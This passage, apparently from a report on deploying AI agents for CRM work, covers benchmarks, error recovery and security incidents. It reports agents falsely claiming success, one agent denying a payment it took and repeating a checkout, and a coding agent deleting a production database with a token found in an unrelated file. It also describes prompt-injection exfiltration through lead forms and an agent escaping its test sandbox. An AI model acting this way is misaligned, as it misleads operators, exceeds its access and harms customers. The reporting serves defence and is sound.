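| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 75.1% | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 60.0% | 80.1% | 70.6% | $5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 78.6% | 67.9% | No list price |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 64.3% | 41.6% | 65.0% | 55.0% | No list price |
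| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 63.1% | 52.4% | $2 |

The top eight systems scored within 2.88 points of each other, or 16 tasks, but their costs vary much more. Claude Opus 5 passed 11 more tasks than GPT-5.6 Luna and cost about 40 times as much.

Customer support was the hardest domain. The sixteen systems averaged 56.35 percent on it, 21 points below travel, the next hardest, and every system scored lower on it than overall. It is also the largest domain, with 125 tasks, so the low scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues don't explain them, but part of the reason may be that the support agent has more tools to choose from than any other and more of its tasks include prohibited actions.

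The sales domain has only 18 tasks, too few for a company to rely on when choosing a model to qualify leads. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all of them, but a system with a true success rate of 85 percent would also get a perfect score in about one attempt in 20. If sixteen such systems took the test independently, there would be a 59 percent chance of at least one perfect score.

On this benchmark, grading only the agents' replies overestimated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined this way. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have passed 94.4 percent of the tasks, 60 more tasks than it did. Not all of these 60 involved a convincing reply about failed work, because the contracts of 153 tasks contain no check on the reply, and such tasks pass automatically when only replies are graded.

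The tasks behind the scores of 58 percent in 2025 and 84 percent in 2026 are too different for the gap to measure progress. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 64 percent on CRM-Agent-Bench, which is higher than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on CRMArena-Pro. Models have improved since then, but comparing these two benchmarks can't show by how much.

### The same task three times

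An agent may handle a late delivery correctly once and get the same request wrong later. To measure this inconsistency, Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in every run, passing 464, 480 and 480 of the 555 tasks, a mean of 85.53 percent. But it passed only 434 tasks, or 78.20 percent, in all three runs. A company that relied on the first run alone would have approved it for 30 tasks that it failed at least once in the next two.

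If every task had the same 85.53 percent chance of success in each run, only 63 percent would pass all three runs, by the same formula as for jobs of several steps. If the agent always passed the same tasks, 85.53 percent would pass all three. The actual figure is closer to the second, so most of the failures fall on the same tasks each time. A company can find those tasks by testing and give them to an employee, but the intermittent failures, though fewer, are harder to catch.

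Claude Opus 5 ranks second by mean score but sixth by consistency, the share of tasks it passed every time, behind the older and cheaper Sonnet 4.6. That gap is only about nine tasks, so it is not a strong reason to prefer Sonnet, but Opus costs more without being visibly more reliable on this test.

### Obeying and finishing

The contracts of 165 tasks contain at least one prohibition. For example, an agent must not take a payment when a customer has asked only for an account balance. Across the sixteen systems, these tasks produced 2,640 trials.

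| Result | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Passed the prohibition checks but failed another | 644 | 24.4% |
| Failed a prohibition check | 232 | 8.8% |

The agents passed the applicable prohibition checks in 91.2 percent of trials but passed the whole contract in only 66.8 percent. An agent can pass the prohibition checks by doing nothing. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions, at 95.2 percent, but it ranked 14th overall among the sixteen agents and made the fewest tool calls per task, so some of its compliance was probably inactivity. An agent can also appear to comply because the surrounding software never offered it the prohibited tool.

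A company should look at both figures, because the failures have different consequences. If an agent obeys the prohibitions but doesn't finish the task, the customer often just has to ask again, while breaking a prohibition may leave the company with something to undo. But the benchmark counts a prohibited attempt even if the software rejected it, so some of the 232 trials did no damage. An agent in the middle group may also have changed the wrong field in a way that the contract's author didn't think to prohibit.

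The systems' pass rate was 82.1 percent on tasks without prohibitions, about 15 points higher than on tasks with them. The two groups contain different tasks, so this gap doesn't prove that prohibitions make agents less capable, and Banerjee and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

### How far to trust the scores

There is little sign that Salesforce skewed the results, although it has an interest in making agents look capable. The code is public, the tested models come from other companies, and more lenient grading would have removed at least a quarter of the failures. The choice of tasks is a better reason for caution. Some are based on five CRM applications that practitioners helped develop, and the rest on 22 workflows from Salesforce's public collection of Agent Script examples. Vendors usually pick examples that their software can handle. Real requests and records are often messier.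 An invented database contains similar names, such as Get Cloudy West and Get Cloudy Consulting, only if someone thought to include them.

The contracts also have gaps. Only 200 of the 555 tasks include a check of any part of the database at the end. In the others, an agent can make an extra change and still pass if the contract doesn't prohibit it. One agent ran a customer's checkout twice, and the benchmark detected the error only because that task included a database check.

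The simulated customers also make mistakes. In a trial with Grok 4.6, which is not among the sixteen systems, the customer only wanted to know the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN it didn't need, and the simulated customer, who had none, made one up. The agent tried this PIN 18 times, and the software rejected it each time. The agent also looked up the order and found that it had arrived, but instead of telling the customer, it kept asking for the PIN until time ran out. The agent should fail this trial, but a real customer would have behaved differently, most likely by hanging up.

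The scores may understate how well current agents perform, because Banerjee and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort and did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 or the other strongest models of late 2026.

The scores also depend on the software around the model, which was the same for all sixteen systems. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building agents instead of running them. One assignment was an agent that answers managers' questions about CRM records. Each model built the agent three times, and only the worst of the three answers to each question counted. Claude Opus 5 scored 73 to 80 percent, depending on the setup, while GPT-5.5 never got above 1 percent. On CRM-Agent-Bench, where both worked inside an agent that people had designed, they were less than two points apart. A company that lets a model build its agents therefore can't assume that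 rankings of how well models run agents will apply.

### Koa and a benchmark with almost the same name

A Salesforce model called Koa scored 87 percent on CRMAgentBench, a test with only 97 tasks in five domains that is separate from the similarly named CRM-Agent-Bench. Salesforce made Koa by further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on synthetic agent tasks, many of them generated from Agent Script (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Salesforce Koa*).

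The 97-task test appears to be easier than the 555-task one. Nemotron without the extra training scored 79 percent on the smaller test and 66 percent in the first run on the larger one, while GPT-5.5 scored 91 and 81 percent. Koa's 87 percent on the smaller test would therefore probably be lower on the larger one, and it shouldn't be ranked above Gemini's 83.60 percent there. On the smaller test, Koa beat Nemotron without the extra training by 8 points but completed about four fewer tasks than either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash.

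Chen and colleagues also report an internal test that compared individual tool calls with correct answers labeled by people. Koa chose the right tool 96.6 percent of the time, but got both the tool and its details right only 84.8 percent of the time. The gap was larger for GPT-5.5, which scored 97.1 and 78.8 percent. When these models made a mistake, they had usually picked the right tool but filled in a detail incorrectly, such as the new address where Bosu wants her sneakers sent.

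This result favors Koa, but on a second set of synthetic examples, judged by language models, GPT-5.5 scored 90.2 percent and Koa 84.7. Salesforce trained Koa for its own tools and workflows, so we would expect it to score well on calls to those tools. A company with unusual processes might benefit less.

### Tests from outside Salesforce

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark created at Microsoft and four universities. The test is independent of Salesforce, but Microsoft is a competitor and has a stake in the results. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Only part of this is CRM work, but the agents have to do much the same things: ask for missing details, follow company policy and change the right records. The benchmark checks the database at the end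 of every task and lets the agent choose its own steps.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average on Thinkingbox-Bench, at 66.50 percent, compared with 82.70 percent in its first run on CRM-Agent-Bench. Longer tasks probably explain part of the difference. The contracts in CRM-Agent-Bench list fewer than two required actions per task on average, while tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench average from 4.4 actions in retail to 8.8 in bookings. Agents in Thinkingbox-Bench also have to follow policies of up to 3,700 words.

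Newer models didn't always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.31 percent, 7 percentage points below the company's older GPT-5.4. Adding the models missing from CRM-Agent-Bench might therefore raise its top score less than expected from their general reputation.

Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every task, which measures consistency much better than three attempts do. Opus 5 completed 47.53 percent of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose average was 9 points lower, did so on only 17.60 percent. The small model Qwen3.8-27B had the largest gap, solving 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time. With a few retries, a vendor could use it to successfully demonstrate almost any task in the benchmark.

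Scores can also be far lower. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested agents in April on work that spans several programs, such as a CRM, an inbox and a calendar. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9 percent of the tasks. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells automation between such programs, and they made tasks harder when models completed them too easily, for instance by adding irrelevant data and records with similar names. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku model scored 97 percent. Because scores depend on how the tasks were chosen, the 9.9 percent doesn't measure how much office work agents can complete in general, nor does the 83.60 percent measure how much CRM work they can.

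Agents often report success when they have failed, so a company that relies on their reports will overestimate how well they work. The agent declared success in 72 percent of Opus 4.7's failures and 91 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Shepard and Salimans often saw an agent process some of the items on a list, such as eight leads, and then write a summary as if it had finished.

Failures that leave a wrong value in the database matter most for a CRM. Li and colleagues gave every failed attempt one main label, and "wrong state update" means the agent made a change that didn't meet the task's requirements. For OpenAI's older o3-pro model, 27.8 percent of failures had this label, or 22 percent of all attempts. For Opus 5, it was 2.0 percent of failures, or 0.7 percent of all attempts. The true figures may be higher, because attempts labeled as tool errors can also contain wrong changes. Even at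 0.7 percent, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a week would make the wrong change in about seven of them.

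## Errors in customer records and how to recover from them

An agent that makes seven wrong changes a week will make about 360 a year, and most of them will look like ordinary entries. How a company finds and repairs them depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Example at Cloud Kicks | What can stop or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The agent cancels Anil Bosu's order instead of Aparna's | Comparing the order's owner with the person who wrote |
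| Wrong value | It enters a discount of 40 percent instead of 14 | A limit on discounts |
| Repeated action | It charges Bosu's card twice | A request key that stays the same on every attempt |
| Half-finished process | It cancels an order but never issues the refund | A stored list of the remaining steps |
| Overwritten newer data | It saves an old phone number over one that an employee has just entered | A version check |
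| Unrequested change | Bosu asks for a delivery date, and it also closes her complaint | Comparing the whole record before and after |
| False claim of success | It tells Bosu that her refund is on the way but never calls the refund tool | Reading the payment record |

### A checkout that ran twice

One failure can involve several of these errors. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a PayPal payment for a $15.50 purchase, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. The agent did all of this correctly and told the simulated customer that she had earned 155 points.

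The customer then asked for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent falsely replied that it had made up its earlier result. On a later turn it ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and left the loyalty balance at 310 points instead of 155. A real customer would probably have paid $31.

Only the check on the final balance failed. The checks on the agent's actions, the details and order of those actions, and its replies all passed. The language model that judged the replies missed that the agent had falsely denied taking a payment.

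The error began when the agent lost track of the steps it had completed. Software that keeps its own list of completed steps and checks it before each payment could have blocked the second checkout, whether or not the agent had kept track of the first.

### When the confirmation gets lost

A broken connection can cause the same error. Suppose an agent converts Aparna Bosu's lead. The database saves a new account, a contact and a $6,000 opportunity, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The agent's software stops waiting for it after 30 seconds.

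The agent can't tell this apart from a request that never arrived. If it doesn't retry, Bosu may have no opportunity, and no salesperson will call her. If it does, it may create a second opportunity for the same order. A CRM that makes converted leads read-only should reject the second attempt, but the model may misread the error message as a failed conversion and create another opportunity by hand. At a probability of 30 percent, Bosu's order would then add $3,600 to the forecast instead of $1,800.

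Retrying is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the software carries it out once or several times. "Set the quantity to 80" is idempotent, but "add 30 pairs" is not. A developer can make almost any database operation idempotent by attaching a request key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt:

```
key = "convert lead " + lead.id

in one transaction:
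    if the list of finished requests contains the key:
        return the saved result
    create the account, contact and opportunity
    mark the lead as converted
    save the key and the result in the list

return the result
```

The second attempt finds the key and returns the result of the first, so the agent can continue as if the confirmation had arrived. The database has to save the key together with the new records. If it saved the key afterwards, a crash in between would leave the records without a key, and the next attempt would duplicate them. The database also has to reject a second copy of the same key, in case both attempts arrive at the same moment.

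If the software makes a new key for every tool call, the repeated $15.50 checkout counts as a new purchase and goes through. A key based on the order number would stop it. A key based on the customer and the amount would stop it too, but would also block Bosu from buying another $15.50 pack of laces next week.

Request keys don't prevent an agent from overwriting newer data. Suppose the agent reads Bosu's deal at 10:00, and her account executive enters a new phone number at 10:01. At 10:02 the agent saves the whole record with a new quantity and the old phone number. To prevent this, the database can give each record a version number that goes up with every save:

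```
read the deal            (quantity 50, version 7)

save quantity = 80 and version = 8
    only if the version is still 7

if the save fails:
    read the deal again and reconsider the change
```

The account executive's edit has already raised the version to 8, so the agent's save fails. The agent then has to check what changed in the record. If it fetches only the new version number and resends the same data, it will still erase the phone number.

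Finally, the software can check the agent's claim of success by reading the records back:

```
found = all opportunities created from this lead

if found contains exactly one, worth $6,000:
    let the agent report success
else:
    hold the reply and alert an employee
```

Ordinary code should make this comparison, because the agent's own report may be wrong. The expected value also has to come from the customer's request. In the repeated checkout, software that read the balance just before the second run would have started from 155 points, calculated an expected balance of 310 and approved the wrong balance. The software needed to compare the final balance with the balance before the customer's first message.

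### Undoing work across several systems

The conversion in the first sketch runs as a transaction, a group of changes that the database completes entirely or not at all. If the server crashes after creating the account and contact, the database removes both when it restarts. Until the transaction finishes, the database usually locks the records so that nobody else works with half-finished data.

This suits a job that takes a fraction of a second. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) looks at transactions that last hours or days, such as processing an insurance claim. While one runs, everyone else who needs the locked records has to wait. Two transactions can also block each other permanently, each waiting for a record that the other has locked. In one analysis the paper cites, the frequency of these deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling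 the number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent. An agent that kept Bosu's account locked while it waited for her to answer an email could hold up the sales team for a weekend.

A single transaction also can't easily cover several companies' databases. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* gives the example of a trip whose flight, hotel and car bookings are in three separate databases. A method called two-phase commit can make separate databases act together, but Third Bit says it doesn't scale. A courier company is also unlikely to let Cloud Kicks lock its bookings.

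Garcia-Molina and Salem's solution is to split the job into a saga, a sequence of short transactions that each release their locks on finishing. Each step T has a compensating action C, which offsets its effect if a later step fails. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, for some j from 0 to n − 1

Suppose Cloud Kicks fills an order by reserving 50 pairs of sneakers, charging Bosu's card and then booking a courier. If no courier can take the order, the software refunds the card and then releases the sneakers. Booking the courier needs no compensating action, because the saga is complete once the booking succeeds.

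A compensating action often can't just put back the old value. If the warehouse had 400 pairs, reserving Bosu's 50 leaves 350. Another customer then buys 20, which leaves 330. Writing 400 back into the database would count 20 pairs that Cloud Kicks has already sold. To cancel the reservation, the software should instead add 50 to the current number, giving 380. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point with airline seats.

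In their design, as each step finishes, the program specifies the compensating action and any details it will need, and the system logs both. This would suit agents well. When the payment succeeds, ordinary code can record how to refund it, so a language model doesn't have to work out the repair later, when the conversation may already be confused.

Compensating actions can fail too, for example when the payment company is offline or the code has a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code or asking a programmer to fix the problem by hand. They write that relying on people is "definitely not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one". The unfinished saga holds no locks while it waits, so the rest of the company can keep working.

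Finishing a job is sometimes better than undoing it. If a bank's computer crashes while calculating interest on every account, it can resume after the last completed account. arc42, a guide to software architecture, describes sagas that combine both approaches. If a step fails before a chosen point, the software can undo the earlier steps, but after that point it must retry the remaining steps until they succeed. Cloud Kicks should therefore send Bosu's confirmation email after this point, because it can't undo sending an email.

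### What a corrected record leaves behind

Garcia-Molina and Salem recognized this limit. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a check by asking the bank to stop payment. They acknowledge that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo.

Other programs may also have used the wrong data before it was corrected. In the published version of the paper, Garcia-Molina and Salem add that the system does not notify transactions that might have read a result before a compensating transaction reversed it.

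Suppose the agent gives Bosu a 40 percent discount instead of 14 and emails her the quote. Her $6,000 order now costs $3,600 instead of $5,160. An employee corrects the record ten minutes later, but Bosu still has the email and may have forwarded it to her boss. Cloud Kicks can apologize and send a new quote, or it can accept the lower price to keep the customer. If the agent had instead told her what a competitor pays for the same sneakers, Cloud Kicks could not undo the disclosure by sending another email.

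The repair therefore has to include everything that used the wrong value during those ten minutes. Someone should find the affected quotes, emails, orders and notes by other agents, and correct each one separately. The company could also hold outgoing quotes for ten minutes, which would slow down sales a little but let an employee who noticed the mistake in time cancel the email.

### Checks, history and backups

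A validation rule tests a change before the database saves it. Cloud Kicks could use one to reject any discount above 20 percent, which would stop the 40 percent discount but not one of 15 percent. Rules that compare fields can catch subtler mistakes. One could block a 90 percent probability on a deal unless the customer has accepted a quote.

It helps to stage large batches of changes, which means saving them as proposals before applying them. Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, lets customers stage changes to their systems. As Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the customer gets a list of differences and can discard individual changes before anything takes effect.

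A CRM could do the same when an agent tidies up 1,000 addresses, listing all the changes for review before applying them. Each new postcode might look fine by itself, but a reviewer would probably notice if 400 customers were about to get the same one. The software should still check each record's version before applying the changes, because a customer may have moved while the list was waiting for review.

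Field history can show the old and new values of a wrongly changed field, when the change was made and which account made it. A backup is a copy of the whole database from an earlier time. The cloud host Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, so a company that relies on these backups and discovers in June that an agent corrupted its records in January has no clean copy left. Railway advises customers with live databases to also export their own copies and use point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to a chosen moment.

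Restoring a whole backup creates errors of its own. Suppose an agent enters wrong addresses for 1,000 customers between 9:00 and 9:20, and Cloud Kicks notices at 17:00. By then, employees and customers have made 300 correct changes, including new orders that people have paid for. Restoring last night's backup would fix the addresses but erase those 300 changes. Field history allows a more selective repair:

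```
for each address the agent changed between 9:00 and 9:20:
    if the field still contains the agent's value:
        put the old value back
    else:
        ask an employee to check it
```

The condition protects customers who have entered a new address since the agent's mistake. If the field history is incomplete, Cloud Kicks can restore the backup to a separate database and copy only the affected addresses. Some hosting companies make it easier to restore a backup without losing current data. Frappe's *Customer Guide* describes recoveries that produce a separate backup instead of automatically overwriting the live site, and Railway keeps the previous storage volume in the customer's project after a restore.

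Even a careful repair can trigger automations, because the CRM treats each restored address as another change. Bosu might get an email thanking her for an address change she never requested, or another agent might redirect a parcel. Cloud Kicks should pause these automations during the repair and then check which ones it needs to run.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Claude Opus 4.6, and its job was to work on PocketOS's software rather than serve customers. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

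According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token (a kind of password that one program uses to access another) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know that it could also be used to delete databases. Railway's API carried out the request immediately, and the deletion took nine seconds.

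When Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. The language model wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. The deletion command, which both Crane and Abdelwahab published, is much better evidence.

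The next morning, people arrived to pick up their rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored database didn't contain the newest customers, but the payment system did and continued to bill them.

Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, but counted from when he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". None of these accounts compares the number of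 records before the deletion with the number after the recovery.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes:

- Crane wrote, before the recovery, that the backups had disappeared because Railway stored them on the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab says that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane had no way to see the difference.
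- Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.
- Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Railway's 30 minutes leave out this wait, so both figures can be correct.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older API command the agent used had no delay. Railway has since added one. Other customers still can't safely rely on Railway's disaster backups. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer called docrocket-mad asked for help after accidentally deleting data. One reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then pointed to Abdelwahab's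 account of the PocketOS recovery and asked for Railway's engineers to look into the case.

A typical CRM agent is unlikely to repeat this exact sequence, because it chooses from a fixed list of tools and can't search a developer's files for tokens. But it may have tools that delete records or merge accounts, so some of the same precautions apply. A company should delay permanent deletion and apply the delay to every route to the database. Railway's missing delay resembles a CRM field that employees must fill in on screen but an agent using the API can skip. The company should also keep backups where the agent's account can't delete them, and practice restoring them before it needs them.

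### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, tried to measure how common such incidents are. They collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, news and online discussions. They cleaned and sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which AI systems harmed an organization without an outside attacker. Both researchers work for Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

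The collection is useful for finding examples, but it can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents worked without incident. Its published categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and they include robotaxis that stopped in traffic. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane and Railway had both announced the recovery a month earlier.

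Only 27 cases were found from January to November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December. Companies were using more agents by then, but people may also have become more likely to report the agents' mistakes.

The categories include 65 cases of deleted data or code and 23 "silent" failures, such as invented records and false test results. Deletions may not be more common, though, because they are easier to notice. PocketOS's customers noticed a missing database by the next morning, while a wrong phone number can remain in a CRM for years without anyone reporting it. To estimate how many silent errors its agent makes, Cloud Kicks would have to take a random sample of the agent's changes and compare each one with what the customer wrote.

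## Hostile messages and excessive access

The repeated checkout and the PocketOS deletion were accidents, but an attacker can cause similar harm on purpose by writing to a company's agent. Suppose someone fills in the enquiry form on the Cloud Kicks website under an invented name and uses the comment box to ask for a list of all the other customers. Delaney would delete the enquiry, but an agent might send the list.

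Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text that an agent is given as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the company's instructions, the conversation and the contents of a record as one long text, and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. The engineer who persuaded Salesforce's early refund agent to accept a "very verified email" had to chat with it, but an attacker using a lead form only has to submit the text. It stays in the record until an employee or an automation asks the agent to process the lead.

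### Three conditions for theft

Lead handling is exposed to data theft because the job combines everything a thief needs. Strangers write the text the agent reads. The agent can see other customers' data because it has to check whether a lead is already in the CRM. It can also send messages out because the company bought it to answer enquiries. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

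In a theft, the hostile text supplies the order, the agent's access supplies the data, and the outgoing message delivers it. Removing any one of them blocks this route:

- If the agent reads only text that employees wrote, an outsider can't give it orders.
- If the agent can see only the enquiry in front of it, it can send the attacker little beyond what the attacker typed.
- If the agent can't send anything out, the list of customers stays inside the company.

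Removing a condition completely is harder than it looks. One agent may summarize the hostile enquiry in a note on the account, and a month later a second agent with wider access may treat the note as the company's own text. Data can also leave without an email when a screen loads an image from an outside server, because the request for the image can include data. Preventing theft doesn't rule out sabotage either, since an agent that can't send messages may still obey an order to overwrite phone numbers.

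### ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed

Researchers have demonstrated theft from Agentforce through a lead form at least three times, with a different way out each time.

Noma Security reported the first case, ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. According to The Hacker News, the researchers submitted a lead with instructions hidden in an ordinary field. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, the agent also collected data on other leads and sent it to an outside server through an image request. Salesforce allowed such requests only to approved domains, but one of them had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on a standard severity scale.

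Salesforce took back the domain. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that the company began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on September 8. Salesforce described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so the list was meant to stop a deceived agent from leaking data, and the company did not claim that its agents could no longer be deceived.

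Capsule Security published PipeLeak on April 15, 2026. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how the attack starts in a similar way, when an employee asks the agent to review a hostile lead. This time the agent fetched many lead records and emailed them out, and the list of trusted web addresses didn't cover email. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, says the tests didn't reach a limit on how many records the agent would send.

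Zenity Labs then found a way around the list. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that SalesBleed hid company names and deal sizes in DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's numerical address. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that the hijacked agent could also post phishing messages in Slack, where employees have good reason to trust their company's agent.

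Salesforce had some warning, because in June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and one of the people who discovered it feared that it could also apply to Agentforce. Microsoft hasn't solved the problem either. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each repair blocks one way of getting data out, but the agent still reads strangers' text and has access to valuable data.

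### A flaw or a setting

According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection in PipeLeak but called the way data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have an employee approve the agent's actions. Capsule blamed insecure default settings, and Paz told VentureBeat that a system isn't really an agent if a human should approve every operation.

Paz overstates this a little, since a company can require approval for outgoing emails and still let the agent research and draft on its own. But approving each email works poorly for mass outreach. Salesforce's own sales agent had sent 156,000 emails by October 2025, and approving them at 15 seconds each would have taken 650 hours.

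The label also affects what customers find out, and perhaps who pays after a theft. Microsoft listed Capsule's similar finding in Copilot Studio in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued neither a catalog entry nor a public advisory for PipeLeak, so customers had to learn about it from Capsule or the press.

Capsule has the better argument. Anyone can write to a public lead form, so an agent that reads the submissions should have safe default settings. Salesforce seems to have moved in that direction. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that the company "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send. A new default doesn't always apply to existing agents, so administrators should check the setting on each one.

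Capsule has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells software that checks agents' actions. It announced $7 million in funding on the day it published PipeLeak. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Salesforce's repairs are good evidence that the findings were real, but they don't show how often criminals use such methods.

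The published accounts of all three cases describe tests by researchers, with no real victims. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Capsule's findings as harm that had already occurred. However, the entry's text is AI-generated and seems to misreport a demonstration as a theft. Real thefts could still have gone unnoticed. In Capsule's test, the employee who triggered the agent saw no sign that any data had left.

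### Stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a website chat program owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce databases of hundreds of companies. Attackers did not need to deceive an AI model in this or the other known thefts of CRM data.

These companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, for instance to save leads from its chats. A customer approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues a token that Drift sends with each request. A thief who sends the same token looks like Drift to Salesforce, so the thief doesn't need an employee's password or the login code sent to the employee's phone. The thief can read whatever the customer allowed Drift to read. If that included support cases, the thief could also find any passwords pasted into them.

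A supplier that holds tokens for many customers can expose all of them at once. In June 2026, attackers broke into the systems that Klue, a market intelligence company, uses to connect to its customers' software. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) lists the security companies Huntress and Tanium among the customers whose Salesforce data the attackers reached. Even these companies, which know more about security than most, had given a supplier access to their records.

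Agents need more connections of this kind. Mintlify's Slack agent used connections managed by a supplier called Composio. In 2026, Mintlify learned that someone might have accessed its users' credentials at Composio. It disabled the affected features, revoked its own credentials with Composio and tried to revoke its customers' credentials. It found no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems.

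### An outside agent at WorkOS

In October 2026 an outside AI agent took customer records from WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software. WorkOS had built an internal tool that let its sales and support staff look up accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was running tests with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems, when the agent escaped its test environment and found the tool.

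The agent first got in on October 25. On October 30 it retrieved records in bulk, including names, phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. WorkOS lists four gaps:

- The tool's API was reachable from the public internet.
- It accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own computers.
- It had no limit on how fast anyone could request records.
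- The company's monitoring missed the activity for five days. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system after the bulk retrieval had ended.

None of these gaps has much to do with AI, and a patient person with little technical skill could have used the same credential. The theft took less human effort with the agent, which found the tool and extracted the records without anyone choosing WorkOS as a target. The tool also combined data from the CRM, support and messaging systems, so one weak credential exposed all three.

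The researcher came forward after WorkOS's first announcement, and a forensics firm matched the evidence to the company's logs. The claim that the data was deleted and never shared rests on the researcher's word, and how the agent escaped remains unexplained. In its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS warned that details of past conversations can make a fraudulent request look genuine. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that WorkOS has since cut off internet access to all its internally developed tools and now tests its public systems with ARTEX itself.

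Companies should expect more intrusions like this. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) describes how quickly criminals adopted the framework. Most of them will not contact the company afterwards to explain what they did.

### Whose account the agent uses

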